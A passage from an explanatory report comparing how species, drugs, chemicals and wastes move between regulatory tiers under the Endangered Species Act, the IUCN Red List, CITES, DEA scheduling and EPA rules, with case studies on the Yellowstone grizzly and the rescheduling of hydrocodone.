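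The proposal would also change the grounds for delisting. Under the current text, a species can be delisted if it "has recovered" or if "new information" exposes a mistake. Under the new text, the only test would be whether the species meets the definition of endangered or threatened, so an agency could more easily delist a species by reinterpreting the old evidence. By 21 July 2026 FWS had completed two other rules from the same package, but not this one.

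One of the completed rules changes how a species is protected after a downgrade. FWS used to give threatened species most of the protections of endangered ones by default, under its "blanket rule". Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* explains that this default no longer covers species that FWS lists as threatened, or moves down to threatened, after 20 August 2026. These species receive only the protections FWS writes for each one. FWS intends to issue those protections together with each move, but the rule sets no deadline, so a species could in principle lose the ban on killing it before any replacement protections exist. FWS must also consider economic impacts when it writes the protections, though it still cannot consider them when choosing the tier.

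### The Yellowstone grizzly

FWS listed the grizzly bear as threatened in the 48 contiguous states in 1975, when biologists estimated that about 136 lived around Yellowstone National Park. It has since tried twice to delist the Yellowstone bears, and federal courts reversed both decisions.

FWS first tried to take Yellowstone grizzlies off the threatened list in 2007. The bears fatten for winter partly on the seeds of whitebark pine, and beetles and a fungal disease were killing the trees. FWS argued that the bears would switch to other foods. In 2011 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that the agency's own data did not support such confidence, since more bears died in years when the seed crop failed. The court also refused to accept scientific uncertainty, which FWS had cited, as a reason to remove protection. Government researchers then studied the bears' diet and reported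 in 2013 that the bears were eating more meat and other foods as the pines declined, with no sign of losing body fat.

With that gap filled, FWS delisted the population again in 2017. It estimated the population at about 700 bears, five times as many as in 1975. Females with young had spread through nearly all of the recovery zone, and growth had slowed in the core of the range, which suggested the habitat there was close to full. Wyoming, Montana and Idaho had agreed to limit deaths and to aim for about 674 bears, the average for 2002 to 2014, with a minimum of 500. Wyoming planned a hunt of up to 22 bears and Idaho a hunt of one.

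A federal judge in Montana, Dana Christensen, halted the hunts days before they were due to open and restored the listing in September 2018. The Ninth Circuit largely agreed in 2020. The courts objected to how FWS had treated three matters, but neither found that there were too few bears.

The most technical of these was the method of counting. The estimate of 700 and the states' target of 674 both relied on a deliberately cautious method. Suppose a new method put the same population at 1,000 bears. States that kept managing for 674 could then let hunters kill about a third of the bears, and by the old method the survivors would number roughly 470, below the floor. FWS at first insisted that the states adjust the target if the method changed, but it dropped the demand when they objected. The courts found that it did so to secure the states' agreement, not because of the science. Researchers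 did revise the method in 2021, and the estimate rose from under 750 to more than 1,000.

FWS had also concluded that the Yellowstone bears, which are cut off from other grizzlies, could stay genetically healthy without new bears. The courts found that it had misread the two studies it cited, since both treated new bears as necessary in the long run. The delisting rule contained no firm commitment to bring any in. Finally, FWS had not properly examined how delisting the Yellowstone population would affect grizzlies elsewhere. Christensen wanted a full review of those other bears, which the Ninth Circuit thought excessive, but it still required the agency to examine the effect on them.

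All three objections concern the years after a delisting, when the Act's restrictions would no longer apply. FWS had good evidence that the population had grown under protection, but this didn't establish that it would last without it. Supporters of delisting reply that the requirements keep changing, because the bears have exceeded the agency's population target for years and each lawsuit adds another condition. Their complaint about the delay is reasonable, but the 674 target would have become unsafe as soon as the estimation method changed.

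In January 2025 FWS rejected requests from Wyoming and Montana to delist their grizzly bears, and proposed to treat the grizzlies of the northern Rockies and Washington as a single threatened population. In July 2026 the Trump administration declared the grizzly recovered, according to *Feds transfer grizzly bear management to states* (Mott, 2026), but did not propose to delist it. *Trump admin proposes to hand states control over grizzlies* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the bears would remain listed as threatened while state agencies took over their management. *Feds move to return threatened grizzly bear management to the states* (Merzbach and Ouellet, 2026) names the states as Wyoming, Montana, Idaho and Washington, and adds that hunting would not immediately be an option.

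The proposal loosens the rules without changing the tier, so FWS doesn't have to pass the delisting test that it has failed twice. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Proposes Rule to Allow More Killing of Grizzly Bears* (2026) objects that just over 2,000 bears survive in the 48 states, in isolated groups on 6 per cent of their historical range. The rule was still a proposal at the end of September. Dawson (2026), in *The Trump administration has a 'safety net'*, reports that a top FWS official called it a safety net in case delisting fails, and that a new push to delist is planned once the rule is final.

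### The IUCN Red List

IUCN's numerical criteria leave assessors less room for argument than the five factors do. A hypothetical frog species, for example, has 1,800 adults and a generation length of three years. It lives in six places within a range of 12,000 square kilometres, and its habitat is shrinking. Its population has fallen steadily by 35 per cent in ten years, or about 23 per cent over the last six. Assessors would test it against all five IUCN criteria.

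| Criterion | The frog | Relevant threshold | Category it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: population decline | 35% in ten years | 30% for Vulnerable, 50% for Endangered | Vulnerable |
| B: small range | 12,000 km², six locations, continuing decline | under 20,000 km² and at most ten locations for Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| C: small population that is still falling | 1,800 adults, down 23% in two generations | under 2,500 adults and a 20% fall for Endangered | Endangered |
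| D: very small population | 1,800 adults | under 1,000 for Vulnerable | none |
| E: calculated probability of extinction | no model exists | 10% within 100 years for Vulnerable | none |

The frog is Endangered, because the most serious result counts.

The estimated decline of a species can span two categories. The 2004 assessment of the green turtle estimated, from counts at 32 sites, that the number of nesting females had fallen by 48 to 67 per cent over three generations. The lower figure would have made the turtle Vulnerable and the higher one Endangered, and the assessors chose Endangered. IUCN asks assessors to be precautionary but realistic when the evidence is uncertain, so they cannot assume the worst case every time.

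IUCN's five-year wait applies only to moves to a lower-threat category. If wardens stop the frog's decline, it stays Endangered until it has gone five years without meeting any of the Endangered criteria, and meeting one again in the fourth year would restart the count. If its population instead fell below 250, it would become Critically Endangered as soon as assessors confirmed the continuing decline.

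IUCN's Criterion A measures decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. Three generations is roughly a century for a green turtle, so an old collapse can keep a long-lived species in a high category long after its numbers have begun to rise. If the cause of the decline is understood, reversible and has ended, IUCN raises the threshold for Endangered from 50 to 70 per cent and for Vulnerable from 30 to 50 per cent. Assessors used these higher thresholds for the sei whale in 2018 because commercial hunting had caused its decline and had largely stopped.

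Correcting a past mistake requires no such wait, but assessors must first recheck the species against every criterion. They also record a code giving the reason for each change. The codes cover genuine change, new information, revised taxonomy, earlier errors in the data or in applying the criteria, and changes to the criteria.

These codes matter for the Red List Index, which tracks whether a group of species is moving towards extinction. Each species gets a weight from 0 for Least Concern to 5 for extinct, with Endangered at 3. For N species, the index is:

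Index = 1 − (sum of the weights) ÷ (5 × N)

In a group of 100 species, one genuine move from Endangered to Least Concern raises the index by 3 ÷ 500, or 0.006. If assessors instead decide that the species was never Endangered, they also change its earlier weight to 0, so the index does not rise. Without this correction, better counts alone could make a government's conservation record appear to improve.

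IUCN attributes the green turtle's improvement to decades of protecting nesting beaches, limiting the hunting of turtles and eggs, and fitting fishing nets with escape hatches. It estimates the global population has grown by about 28 per cent since the 1970s. That growth is good evidence of a real recovery, but it doesn't fully explain the move. To reach Least Concern, the turtle had to fall short of the thresholds for Vulnerable as well as Endangered, over a period that begins long before the 1970s. The earlier estimate also came from only 32 sites, so better data may account for part of the difference.

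### CITES

Governments decide whether a species moves between the CITES appendices. Any member country may propose a move, and the members vote at a conference held about every three years. A change to Appendix I or II needs two-thirds of the votes, not counting abstentions. This applies to both upgrades and downgrades, so just over a third of the votes can block either.

CITES members set out their criteria in Resolution Conf. 9.24, which they adopted in 1994 and have revised several times. A species belongs in Appendix I if trade affects or may affect it and it has a small wild population, a restricted range or a marked decline. A small population or restricted range counts only if there is a further sign of vulnerability, such as falling numbers. The resolution's guideline figures include 5,000 individuals for a small population and a fall of half within ten years or three generations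 for a marked recent decline, though the members caution in the text that these may not suit every species.

An annex to the resolution contains the precautionary measures. When members are unsure about a species' status or the effect of trade, they must act in the best interest of its conservation and in proportion to the expected risk. They can't move a species straight from Appendix I to unregulated trade. They must first transfer it to Appendix II and monitor the effects of trade for at least two intervals between conferences, or about six years.

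A species can move from Appendix I to Appendix II only if it no longer meets the criteria for Appendix I and members have some assurance about future trade. Lack of demand is enough if the move won't stimulate trade in other Appendix I species or make enforcement harder for them. Otherwise, members must be satisfied that the countries where the species lives control exports and enforce the rules, or they must attach an export quota or another special measure. They used this last option in 1997, when they moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to Appendix II with tight limits on the sale of ivory. Elephants in most other countries stayed in Appendix I.

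The conference in Samarkand in November and December 2025 moved the oceanic whitetip shark from Appendix II to Appendix I. Fisheries have depleted this shark across much of its range, partly for its fins. Appendix II had required trade permits since 2014, but the trade continued. No precautionary waiting period applied, because the shark was moving to a stricter appendix. The members rejected Namibia's proposals to reopen trade in rhino horn and stockpiled ivory. They also refused to add the other freshwater eels to Appendix II, which has included the European eel since 2009.

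The changes took effect on 5 March 2026, ninety days after the conference closed. A country that objects to a listing can enter a reservation within those ninety days, and it then counts as a non-member for trade in that species. This lets an outvoted government avoid a stricter listing, though it must still provide comparable paperwork when it trades with members that accepted the listing.

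## Who may ask for a move, and who must prove the case?

Only member governments can propose moving a species between the CITES appendices. Under US law, private citizens can also ask to move a species or a drug. A petition to protect a species triggers deadlines that courts will enforce, but a petition to reschedule a drug has no fixed deadline and can wait for years.

### Petitions for species

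When someone petitions to list or delist a species, the agency first decides whether the petition presents substantial information that the move "may be warranted". The U.S. Code gives it 90 days to decide, "to the maximum extent practicable". The petitioner needs only enough evidence to justify a closer look, not proof that the species is in danger.

Some petitions fail even this test. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *90-Day Finding on Petitions To List the Atlantic Horseshoe Crab* (2026) rejected two petitions because they did not present enough information. The Center for Biological Diversity's *West Coast Fox, Three Fish One Step Closer to Endangered Species Act* (2026) reports that petitions for the Cascade red fox and three fish from Goose Lake, on the Oregon-California border, passed in July 2026.

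The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2025) explains that a positive answer leads to a full review of the species' status. The agency must publish its conclusion within 12 months of receiving the petition. If it finds that the move is warranted, it must promptly propose a rule; if not, the petition ends. The agency may also find that the move is "warranted but precluded", meaning it agrees with the petitioner but has to deal with other pending proposals first. It can give this answer only if it is also making "expeditious progress" in adding and removing other species.

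When FWS believes a species is in danger but has more urgent ones to deal with first, it puts the species on a list of candidates, as it explains in *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife*. Candidates don't receive the Act's protections, though the agency must monitor them and use its emergency power if one is at significant risk. The law also treats the petition as refiled on the date of the finding, so the agency must justify any further delay within a year. Without this option, an agency with a backlog would have to reject these species or neglect the more urgent ones. The drawback is that the agency can keep making the same finding and delaying a decision to list the species.

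Petitioners can sue over a rejection at either stage, or over a finding that a listing is precluded. Anyone may also sue when the agency misses a deadline, as the law professor Eric Biber notes in Legal Planet's *On "pretextual" listings of species for protection under the Endangered Species Act* (2012). A court can then order the agency to decide by a set date, but the species stays unlisted until the agency acts. In November 2026 FWS proposed to protect Blanding's turtle and five other species. Conservation groups had first petitioned for them between 2007 and 2012, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Six Imperiled Species Proposed for Endangered Species Act Protections* (2026).

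### Petitions for drugs

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Initiation of proceedings for rulemaking* requires anyone who petitions DEA to move a drug to send five copies of the petition, including the text of the proposed rule and a statement of the grounds for it. The grounds must summarise any relevant medical or scientific evidence the petitioner knows of. As worded, this includes unfavourable evidence. DEA may refuse to accept a petition that leaves any of this out.

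DEA must tell the petitioner "within a reasonable period of time" whether it has accepted the petition. It may deny an accepted petition, also within a reasonable period, if the grounds "are not sufficient to justify the initiation of proceedings". The regulation doesn't specify how strong the grounds must be, and it sets no deadline for deciding a petition that DEA has accepted but not denied.

A drug petitioner can still ask a court to compel action that DEA has unreasonably delayed, under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The court then has to judge whether the delay is unreasonable, given the agency's workload and the complexity of the evidence. Someone whose species petition has gone unanswered for 13 months only has to show that the legal deadline has passed.

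Under the Code of Federal Regulations, any interested person can require DEA to hold a hearing once it has begun proceedings. It is less settled who may take part. In its *Request for Reconsideration* (2026), the campaign group Students for Sensible Drug Policy disputed the narrow test DEA used to decide who could take part in the marijuana hearing.

### Do petitioners choose the right species?

An enforceable right to petition lets outsiders decide how an agency spends part of its time. Legal Planet's *Petitions, agency expertise and dispersed information in environmental law* cites Justice Stephen Breyer among those who argue that public pressure makes the regulation of environmental risks less rational. Schiff (2012), in *Does "democracy" help the Endangered Species Act?*, complains that environmental groups filed "mega petitions" for hundreds of species at once, which FWS could not answer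 on time, and then collected legal fees when they sued. Schiff also suspects that petitioners often want to block a development and use the species as a pretext.

In *Officious Intermeddlers or Citizen Experts?*, Biber and Brosi tested whether outsiders' petitions and lawsuits lead FWS to list less deserving species. They compared species listed this way with those FWS had chosen itself, and found the outsiders' species "at least as deserving" of protection. The differences in threat between the two groups were not statistically significant.

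Brosi and Biber followed this with a larger study in *Science* in 2012, covering 913 land and freshwater species that the government had listed since 1986. FWS gives each listed species a recovery priority score based on how threatened it is, whether it is a full species or a subspecies, and whether protecting it conflicts with development. They used the first score published after each listing to compare the species that FWS had picked with those that citizens had petitioned for, sued over, or both.

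The species citizens picked were more threatened on average than those FWS picked. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 2,000 samples. But most of the evidence for the gap came from lawsuits. Species involved in lawsuits were clearly more threatened than other species, while the difference between petitioned and unpetitioned species was not statistically significant. Brosi concludes in Emory University's *Democracy works for Endangered Species Act* (2012) that citizens on average do a better job than FWS of picking threatened species. For petitions alone, the data support only the claim that citizens do about as well.

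As critics claimed, the species that citizens proposed were more likely to conflict with development, and more of them were subspecies. But species that conflicted with development were also more threatened than those that didn't, whoever had proposed them, as one would expect given that development destroys habitat. Among the species that conflicted with development, those that citizens had proposed were again more threatened. Biber therefore replies to Schiff that a "pretextual listing" has no meaning under the Act, because listing depends on how threatened a species is, regardless of the petitioner's motives. Someone who wants to stop a housing estate has a reason to find out which rare animals live on the site, and this can bring a threatened species to the agency's attention.

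Biber's reply addresses motives better than workload. The study includes only species that FWS eventually listed, because only those have scores, so it can't measure the staff time spent on failed petitions. Brosi and Biber did find that FWS listed a higher proportion of petitioned species than of its own candidates, but they couldn't test the difference statistically because the two sets of data were collected differently. The timing of the scores is another weakness. People often sue because the agency has been slow, and a species may decline while the case goes on, so some of the extra threat to litigated species could result from the delay.

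The best argument for petitions is that no agency could find all the threatened species by itself. The United States has more than 100,000 species of plants and animals, and often only a few specialists know much about any one of them. Petitions let those specialists tell the agency what they know.

In 2011 FWS unsuccessfully asked Congress to cap its spending on citizens' petitions. In 2016 the two wildlife agencies restricted petitions through their own rules. Common Dreams' *Obama Administration Finalizes New Rules Impeding Citizens' Ability* (2016) reports that a petition could now cover only one species, and that petitioners had to give 30 days' notice before filing to every state where the species might live. Wilcox and Elderd, in *The Endangered Species Act petitioning process*, had found that most petitions already named a single species, so the first change was aimed mainly at mega-petitions,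 which named many. FWS used the notice rule to reject a petition for the wild horses of the Pryor Mountains, which led to the lawsuit *Friends of Animals v. Deb Haaland*. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the petitioners in 2021.

### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive?

A petition only gets the agency to consider a move. When the evidence is weak on both sides, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

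At a DEA hearing, whoever proposes to issue, amend or repeal a rule must prove the case, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Burden of proof*. DEA had to do so when it tried to put DOI and DOC, two psychedelic drugs, in Schedule I. SSDP's *Petitioners Joint Post Hearing Brief* (2025), filed by opponents of the move, gives the standard as a preponderance of the evidence. Under that standard, DEA had to show that its case was more likely right than wrong, and the drugs had to stay off the schedules if the evidence was evenly balanced.

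The same rule applies when DEA proposes a downgrade, so evenly balanced evidence leaves the drug in the stricter schedule. The burden of proof protects the current schedule, whether strict or loose. The first placement is therefore very important, even though it may rest on little evidence. Congress put many drugs in Schedule I in 1970, so DEA never had to prove that they belonged there.

Species law also favours the existing tier. After the agency proposes a move, it normally has one year to finish the rule, plus up to six months if there is substantial disagreement about the data. If it finds the evidence insufficient, it must withdraw the proposal and may not repeat it without enough new information. A species with uncertain prospects therefore keeps its current status, whether it is unlisted or already protected.

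Under American pesticide law, anyone who wants to cancel a pesticide's registration or change its classification must first present a case for doing so, according to J. J. Keller's *Order of proceeding and burden of proof*. This keeps people from forcing a manufacturer to defend its product without presenting any evidence against it. The supporter of the registration then bears the ultimate burden of persuasion, so the manufacturer loses if the evidence is still inconclusive at the end of the hearing.

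### The lobstermen's case

Officials can also respond to uncertainty by choosing cautious assumptions when they estimate a risk. In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the fisheries service could not do this for an endangered whale. The whale's listing was undisputed, and the case concerned a later step, in which the service judges whether a government-licensed activity is likely to jeopardise a listed species.

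About 368 North Atlantic right whales were left, down from almost 500 in 2011. Many die after becoming entangled in fishing gear. Between 2010 and 2018, investigators traced two entanglement deaths to gear from the United States. The true number was almost certainly higher, because most entanglements cannot be traced to a country and most dead whales are never found. The National Marine Fisheries Service assumed that American fisheries caused half of the deaths of unknown origin and half of the undocumented ones. On that basis, it estimated that the lobster and Jonah crab fisheries killed about 46 whales a decade.

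The service explained that when the data allowed a range of values, it generally chose the one that implied more risk to the species. It conceded its model "very likely" overestimated the chance that the population would decline. It believed it had to choose this way because a 1979 congressional report had referred to giving "the benefit of the doubt to the species". The restrictions that followed would cost lobstermen an estimated $50 million to $90 million over six years.

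The court held that the Act requires the service to determine what is likely, meaning more likely than not, using the best available data rather than the most pessimistic. A sentence in a committee report could not change that. The judges observed that when Congress wants extra caution, it says so in the law, as it did when it required "an adequate margin of safety" for air quality standards. They added that a presumption in favour of one protected species can harm another. They struck down the service's analysis for the two fisheries but left the fishing restrictions in force while the service reconsidered them.

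The ruling's requirements depend on how uncertain the evidence is. Suppose the data are consistent with anything from 5 to 45 deaths a decade, and 15 is the most likely figure. The service's policy would have pushed its estimate towards 45, while the court would require 15. If the data gave no basis for any reasoned prediction, the service would have to disregard the effect.

*Turning Tides*, an article in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, criticises the decision for going against what Congress said in 1979. The court has a good answer, since Congress softened the Act's wording that same year from "not jeopardize" to "not likely to jeopardize". The court's instruction to disregard unpredictable effects is harder to defend, because it treats an unknown number of deaths as zero and so gives the least protection to the animals whose deaths are hardest to observe.

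The court did not rule on how agencies should list species. But the listing provisions also call for the best available data, so an agency that upgraded a species on deliberately pessimistic assumptions would probably face the same objection. CITES members have avoided this problem by writing their precautionary rule into the listing criteria. The decision can be reconciled with the 2011 grizzly ruling, because in both cases the court required evidence for the agency's own conclusion. FWS could not use uncertainty as a reason to remove the grizzly's protection, and the fisheries service could not use it as a reason to assume the worst.

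### Automatic listing when a deadline passes

If an agency ignores a petition about a drug or species, the item stays where it is. A law on toxic chemicals reverses this for some petitions. The Toxics Release Inventory is a public record of the chemicals that industrial facilities release. Facilities that use more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report their releases of it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year.

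Under the U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms* (2011), anyone may petition EPA to add or remove a chemical based on its effects on human health. Within 180 days, EPA must either begin a rulemaking or publish its reasons for refusing. If it does neither, an ordinary petitioner has to go to court. But when a state governor petitions to add a chemical, it goes on the list after 180 days unless EPA has begun a rulemaking or explained why the petition falls short. Governors may also cite harm to the environment, which ordinary petitioners may not. The U.S. Code's wording on governors' petitions was the same in May 2025. EPA's regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, give elected tribal leaders the same power as governors.

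Automatic listing applies only to requests to add a chemical. If a governor asks EPA to remove one and EPA doesn't answer, the chemical stays on the list. A missed deadline can therefore increase disclosure but never reduce it. The law limits who can trigger an automatic listing, so EPA is unlikely to face hundreds at once.

EPA can stop the automatic listing just by starting a rulemaking, and the petition provision sets no deadline for finishing one, so the rule guarantees a response within six months but not a decision. A default like this is also easier to accept when the consequences of listing are modest. Adding a chemical to the inventory by mistake causes unnecessary paperwork, but putting a drug in Schedule I by default would expose people to criminal charges.

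The test for removing a chemical from the list also differs from the drug and species rules. EPA may remove a chemical if it finds too little evidence to meet any of the listing criteria. Nobody has to prove that the chemical is safe, so inconclusive evidence can be a reason to remove it.

### Excluding one facility's waste

Tiers usually apply to a whole class, even when some members are much less dangerous than others. For example, many entries on EPA's hazardous-waste lists cover all the waste from a particular industrial process, though two factories that use the process may produce quite different waste. A factory can therefore petition EPA to exclude, or "delist", its own waste. According to EPA, the company that generates the waste starts the delisting process and prepares the petition. European law gives developers of AI models a comparable right to request a reassessment.

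The burden of proof is entirely on the company. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Petitions to amend part 261 to exclude a waste* requires it to show that its waste meets none of the criteria for which that kind of waste was listed. If EPA has reason to suspect another danger, such as a chemical that the original listing did not consider, the company must rule that out as well. It must test at least four samples, taken over a long enough period to show how much the waste varies. It must also describe its manufacturing process and assess whether that process could produce waste unlike the samples.

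Under this arrangement, the party that will gain from the downgrade and has the best access to the waste pays for the evidence. That party also has a motive to pick favourable samples, so the rule requires the names and qualifications of the people who did the testing, and a signed certification under penalty of law that the information is true. EPA may ask for more data, and it may exclude only part of the waste if the results vary too much.

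A successful petition helps only the facility that filed it. In *Hazardous Waste Management System* (2010), EPA moved to exclude one waste from an ExxonMobil refinery in Beaumont, Texas. Another refinery with similar waste would have to submit its own samples. Excluded waste can still count as hazardous if it has a dangerous property such as flammability or corrosiveness.

The general rule covers only the evidence that a company must provide before EPA decides. EPA sets later conditions in the individual exclusions. These conditions commonly require the company to keep testing its waste and report results above set limits, and let EPA reopen the decision if new data show the waste is more dangerous than the original samples suggested.

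## How long do moves take, and what does delay cost?

If the Fish and Wildlife Service agrees with a petition to protect a species, the final rule should come about two years after the petition. Congress set this timetable in 1982, according to the World Economic Forum's *Endangered species wait an average of 12 years to get on the list* (2016). Ordinary drug scheduling has no overall timetable. In practice both systems can take more than a decade, although the measured waits depend heavily on which species or drugs researchers count and what starting date they use.

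### The wait for species

*Taxa, petitioning agency, and lawsuits affect time spent awaiting listing* (Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald, 2016) examined 1,338 species that the government listed between 1973 and 2014. Their median time under review was 12.1 years. Plants and invertebrates waited longer than vertebrates, but individual waits varied widely. The island night lizard waited just over a year, and the prairie fringed orchid waited nearly 15 years.

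Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson's *Too few, too late* (2022) found shorter waits. It measured each wait from the date of the petition and grouped species by that date.

| Petition filed | Species in the sample | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 49 | 5.9 years |
| 2000–2009 | 203 | 9.1 years |
| 2010–2020 | 26 | 3.0 years |

The fall to three years exaggerates the improvement, because the sample includes only species listed by 2020. If FWS received petitions for two species in 2012, listed one in 2015 and never decided on the other, only the three-year wait would enter the figures. The most recent group can't include any long waits, because not enough time had passed by 2020.

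In 2010, the Center for Biological Diversity petitioned FWS to list 404 freshwater and wetland species from the southeastern United States. *How many species in the United States warrant consideration* (Greenwald, Kemppinen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51 of them are now on the list and 159 are still waiting for a decision 15 years later. The paper's authors all work for the Center, so they have an interest in the result, but the count of undecided species is easy to check.

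Species that died out while waiting are much harder to count, because an extinct species usually leaves the queue without being listed. Eberhard and colleagues found six that FWS had listed when no individuals were known to survive in the wild. FWS judged two of the 404 southeastern species to be extinct when it first answered the petition, though they may have disappeared before anyone filed it. Many other species were close to extinction when they received protection. Among species listed between 1985 and 1991, the median population was 1,075 for vertebrates and under 120 for plants, and Eberhard and colleagues found no significant change in later years. They suspect that most of these populations had collapsed long before, so faster decisions would not have prevented the original decline. Faster decisions might still have saved some of what was left. *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered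 Species Act* estimates that the Act has prevented 291 extinctions and notes that few species have died out once listed.

### Hydrocodone, 1999 to 2014

Hydrocodone is an opioid painkiller almost as strong as oxycodone. In 1970 Congress put it in Schedule II, but put pills that combined a limited dose of it with another medicine, such as aspirin, in Schedule III. At the time, doctors used hydrocodone mainly to treat coughs. By the 1990s the combination pills, the best known being Vicodin, had become common painkillers, and patients could refill a prescription several times without seeing a doctor again.

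Ronald Dougherty, who had run a drug treatment centre in Syracuse, New York, petitioned DEA in 1999 to move hydrocodone pills to Schedule II. Twelve years later, with the petition still undecided, Fox News published an Associated Press investigation that reported about 80 per cent of the centre's patients were on hydrocodone. Many had become addicted after a doctor prescribed it for an injury or an operation.

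| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| DEA considers the petition before consulting HHS | 1999 to July 2004 | about 5 years |
| HHS evaluates the pills and recommends keeping them in Schedule III | July 2004 to March 2008 | 3 years 8 months |
| DEA asks HHS to look again, with more data | March 2008 to 2009 | about a year |
| HHS re-evaluates and recommends Schedule II | 2009 to December 2013 | over 4 years |
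| DEA writes and publishes its proposal | December 2013 to February 2014 | 10 weeks |
| DEA takes comments and issues the final rule | February to August 2014 | 6 months |

The stages involving the public took only six months out of fifteen years. DEA received 573 comments, 52 per cent for the move and 41 per cent against, and nobody asked for a hearing. The rule took effect on 6 October 2014.

Emergency visits linked to non-medical use of hydrocodone rose from 19,221 in 2000 to 86,258 in 2009. The head of DEA called Vicodin abuse "staggering" in 2004, the year the agency finally consulted HHS. DEA (2014) also cites surveys from 2002 to 2011 in which twice as many high school seniors reported misusing Vicodin as OxyContin, a Schedule II drug. In 2011, 58 members of Congress backed a bill to reschedule the pills. In 2012, Congress instead ordered FDA to hold a public meeting. At that meeting,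 in January 2013, FDA's advisers voted 19 to 10 for moving the pills to Schedule II.

FDA hesitated because it thought stricter controls could limit patients' access to pain medicine, a view that Patient Care's *FDA Revisits Hydrocodone Reclassification* describes as long-held. Patients shared this worry, and 32 of the 35 people who commented on the rule as users of the drug opposed it. One woman with a spinal disease told the Associated Press that she already drove 130 miles round trip to see a pain specialist.

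#### What the upgrade did

In an FDA-funded study, Christopher Jones and colleagues compared the three years before the DEA rescheduled hydrocodone with the year after, using a database covering nearly 80 per cent of the prescriptions that American pharmacies fill. Hydrocodone prescriptions fell by 22 per cent, or 26.3 million, and tablets by 16 per cent, or 1.1 billion, according to The Hospitalist's *DEA's rescheduling of hydrocodone tied to declines in prescribing* (2016). The end of refills accounted for 74 per cent of the fall in prescriptions. Prescriptions for other opioid combinations rose by about 5 per cent, far too little to offset the fall.

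Mezher (2016), in *Dramatic Drop in Hydrocodone Combo Prescriptions After DEA Rescheduling*, points out that hydrocodone prescribing had already declined by 6 to 8 per cent over the previous three years. A drop of 22 per cent in one year is much too steep to be explained by that trend. Tablets fell less than prescriptions, which implies that the average prescription grew by about 8 per cent. Doctors who could no longer authorise refills seem to have prescribed more at the start. Surgical patients fit this pattern. Michigan OPEN's *Association of Hydrocodone Schedule Change with Opioid Prescriptions Following Surgery* reports that the first prescription after an operation grew by the equivalent of seven hydrocodone tablets.

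The effect on health is much less clear. In *More Restrictive DEA Scheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products Substantially Reduced the Number*, Walley (2016) notes that the study didn't measure overdoses, addiction or the treatment of pain, or count opioids sold without a second painkiller. *Effects of hydrocodone rescheduling on opioid use outcomes*, by Usmani, Hollmann and colleagues, later reviewed 44 studies. Hydrocodone use generally fell, but nine studies found more prescribing of tramadol, another opioid, and five found more of oxycodone. Few of the 44 had data on deaths or abuse.

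Beheshti (2023), in *The Impact of Opioids on the Labor Market*, compared areas where hydrocodone prescribing fell sharply with areas where it fell less. Employment improved in the areas with larger falls, but drug arrests also grew faster there. Beheshti found some evidence of fewer deaths from illicit opioids, but a rise in other drug deaths cancelled this out.

These results make it difficult to estimate how much harm the delay did. Robert DuPont, who heads a drug policy institute, called the delay "inexcusable" given how many people had died of hydrocodone overdoses. But an earlier upgrade would have prevented only some of those deaths, and some users would have switched to other drugs. The results from 2014 may also be a poor guide to the effect of an upgrade in 2000, when far fewer people were misusing the pills and so fewer might have looked for a replacement.

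### New medicines and the 2015 deadline

A new medicine that people might abuse can't go on sale until the DEA has scheduled it, even after the FDA has approved it. Until then, patients have less access to it than to a Schedule II drug, which doctors can prescribe.

The average wait between a drug's approval and its final scheduling rose from 49.3 days in 1997–1999 to 237.6 days in 2009–2013, according to Representative Joe Pitts in the House debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Improving Regulatory Transparency for New Medical Therapies Act* (2015). JD Supra traces these figures to a review by the Epilepsy Foundation, a patients' group that wanted faster decisions. Waits also varied widely between drugs. The Pink Sheet's *Merck Suvorexant Scheduled, But DEA Delays Remain an Issue* (2014) reports that DEA scheduled the sleeping pill suvorexant about two weeks after its approval in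 August 2014, while some drugs had waited a year.

Pitts added that DEA had not departed from FDA's recommendation on a new drug since 1996. Both agencies examine the same eight factors, and DEA's review had been adding months without changing the result. The delay also used up part of a company's period of exclusive rights to sell its drug. The FDA Law Blog's *Under Control* (2015) recounts how Eisai, the maker of the epilepsy drug Fycompa, sued DEA to force a proposal and then sued FDA over the lost time. Eisai lost the case against FDA in September 2015, but Congress changed the law two months later.

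An earlier bill, approved by the House Judiciary Committee in 2014, would have given DEA 120 days to begin scheduling a drug and another 60 to finish after comments closed and FDA approved the drug. The final law's 90-day limit was more realistic because DEA could take comments and hold any hearing after scheduling the drug. The Pink Sheet reported that DEA met the limit for the epilepsy drug Briviact (*New Scheduling Schedule*), but one case doesn't show how far the average wait fell. The 90 days start only when DEA has both FDA's approval and HHS's recommendation. The law doesn't limit the wait before then, so a slow recommendation can still delay a medicine.

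### Why moves take so long

Some of the delay comes from missing evidence. NatureServe, an organisation that tracks rare species, ranks more than 10,000 American species as imperilled, but Greenwald and colleagues estimate that almost 80 per cent lack enough information about threats for FWS to consider listing them. Waiting for evidence can also prevent mistakes. The Center for Biological Diversity has withdrawn 139 of its 404 southeastern species from consideration after biologists found more populations, revised the classification or concluded that the threat had lessened.

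The government also listed more species in years with larger listing budgets, according to Puckett and colleagues. Eberhard and colleagues report that the inflation-adjusted listing budget fell from $25.9 million in 2010 to $20.1 million in 2020. Part of this shortage may be FWS's own choice. In a release carried by Common Dreams (2016), the Center for Biological Diversity complained that FWS routinely requested less than it needed and had asked Congress since 1998 to cap its listing budget.

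The effect of politics is harder to separate from that of funding, but Puckett and colleagues found that the rate of listing differed between policy periods, which roughly matched presidencies, even after they allowed for the budget. According to the release, there were 499 listings under Clinton, 62 in eight years under George W. Bush and 232 under Obama by August 2016. The low figure under Bush could be due to reluctance to restrict landowners or a change in how staff spent their time. Eberhard and colleagues found no clear link between funding and the party in power.

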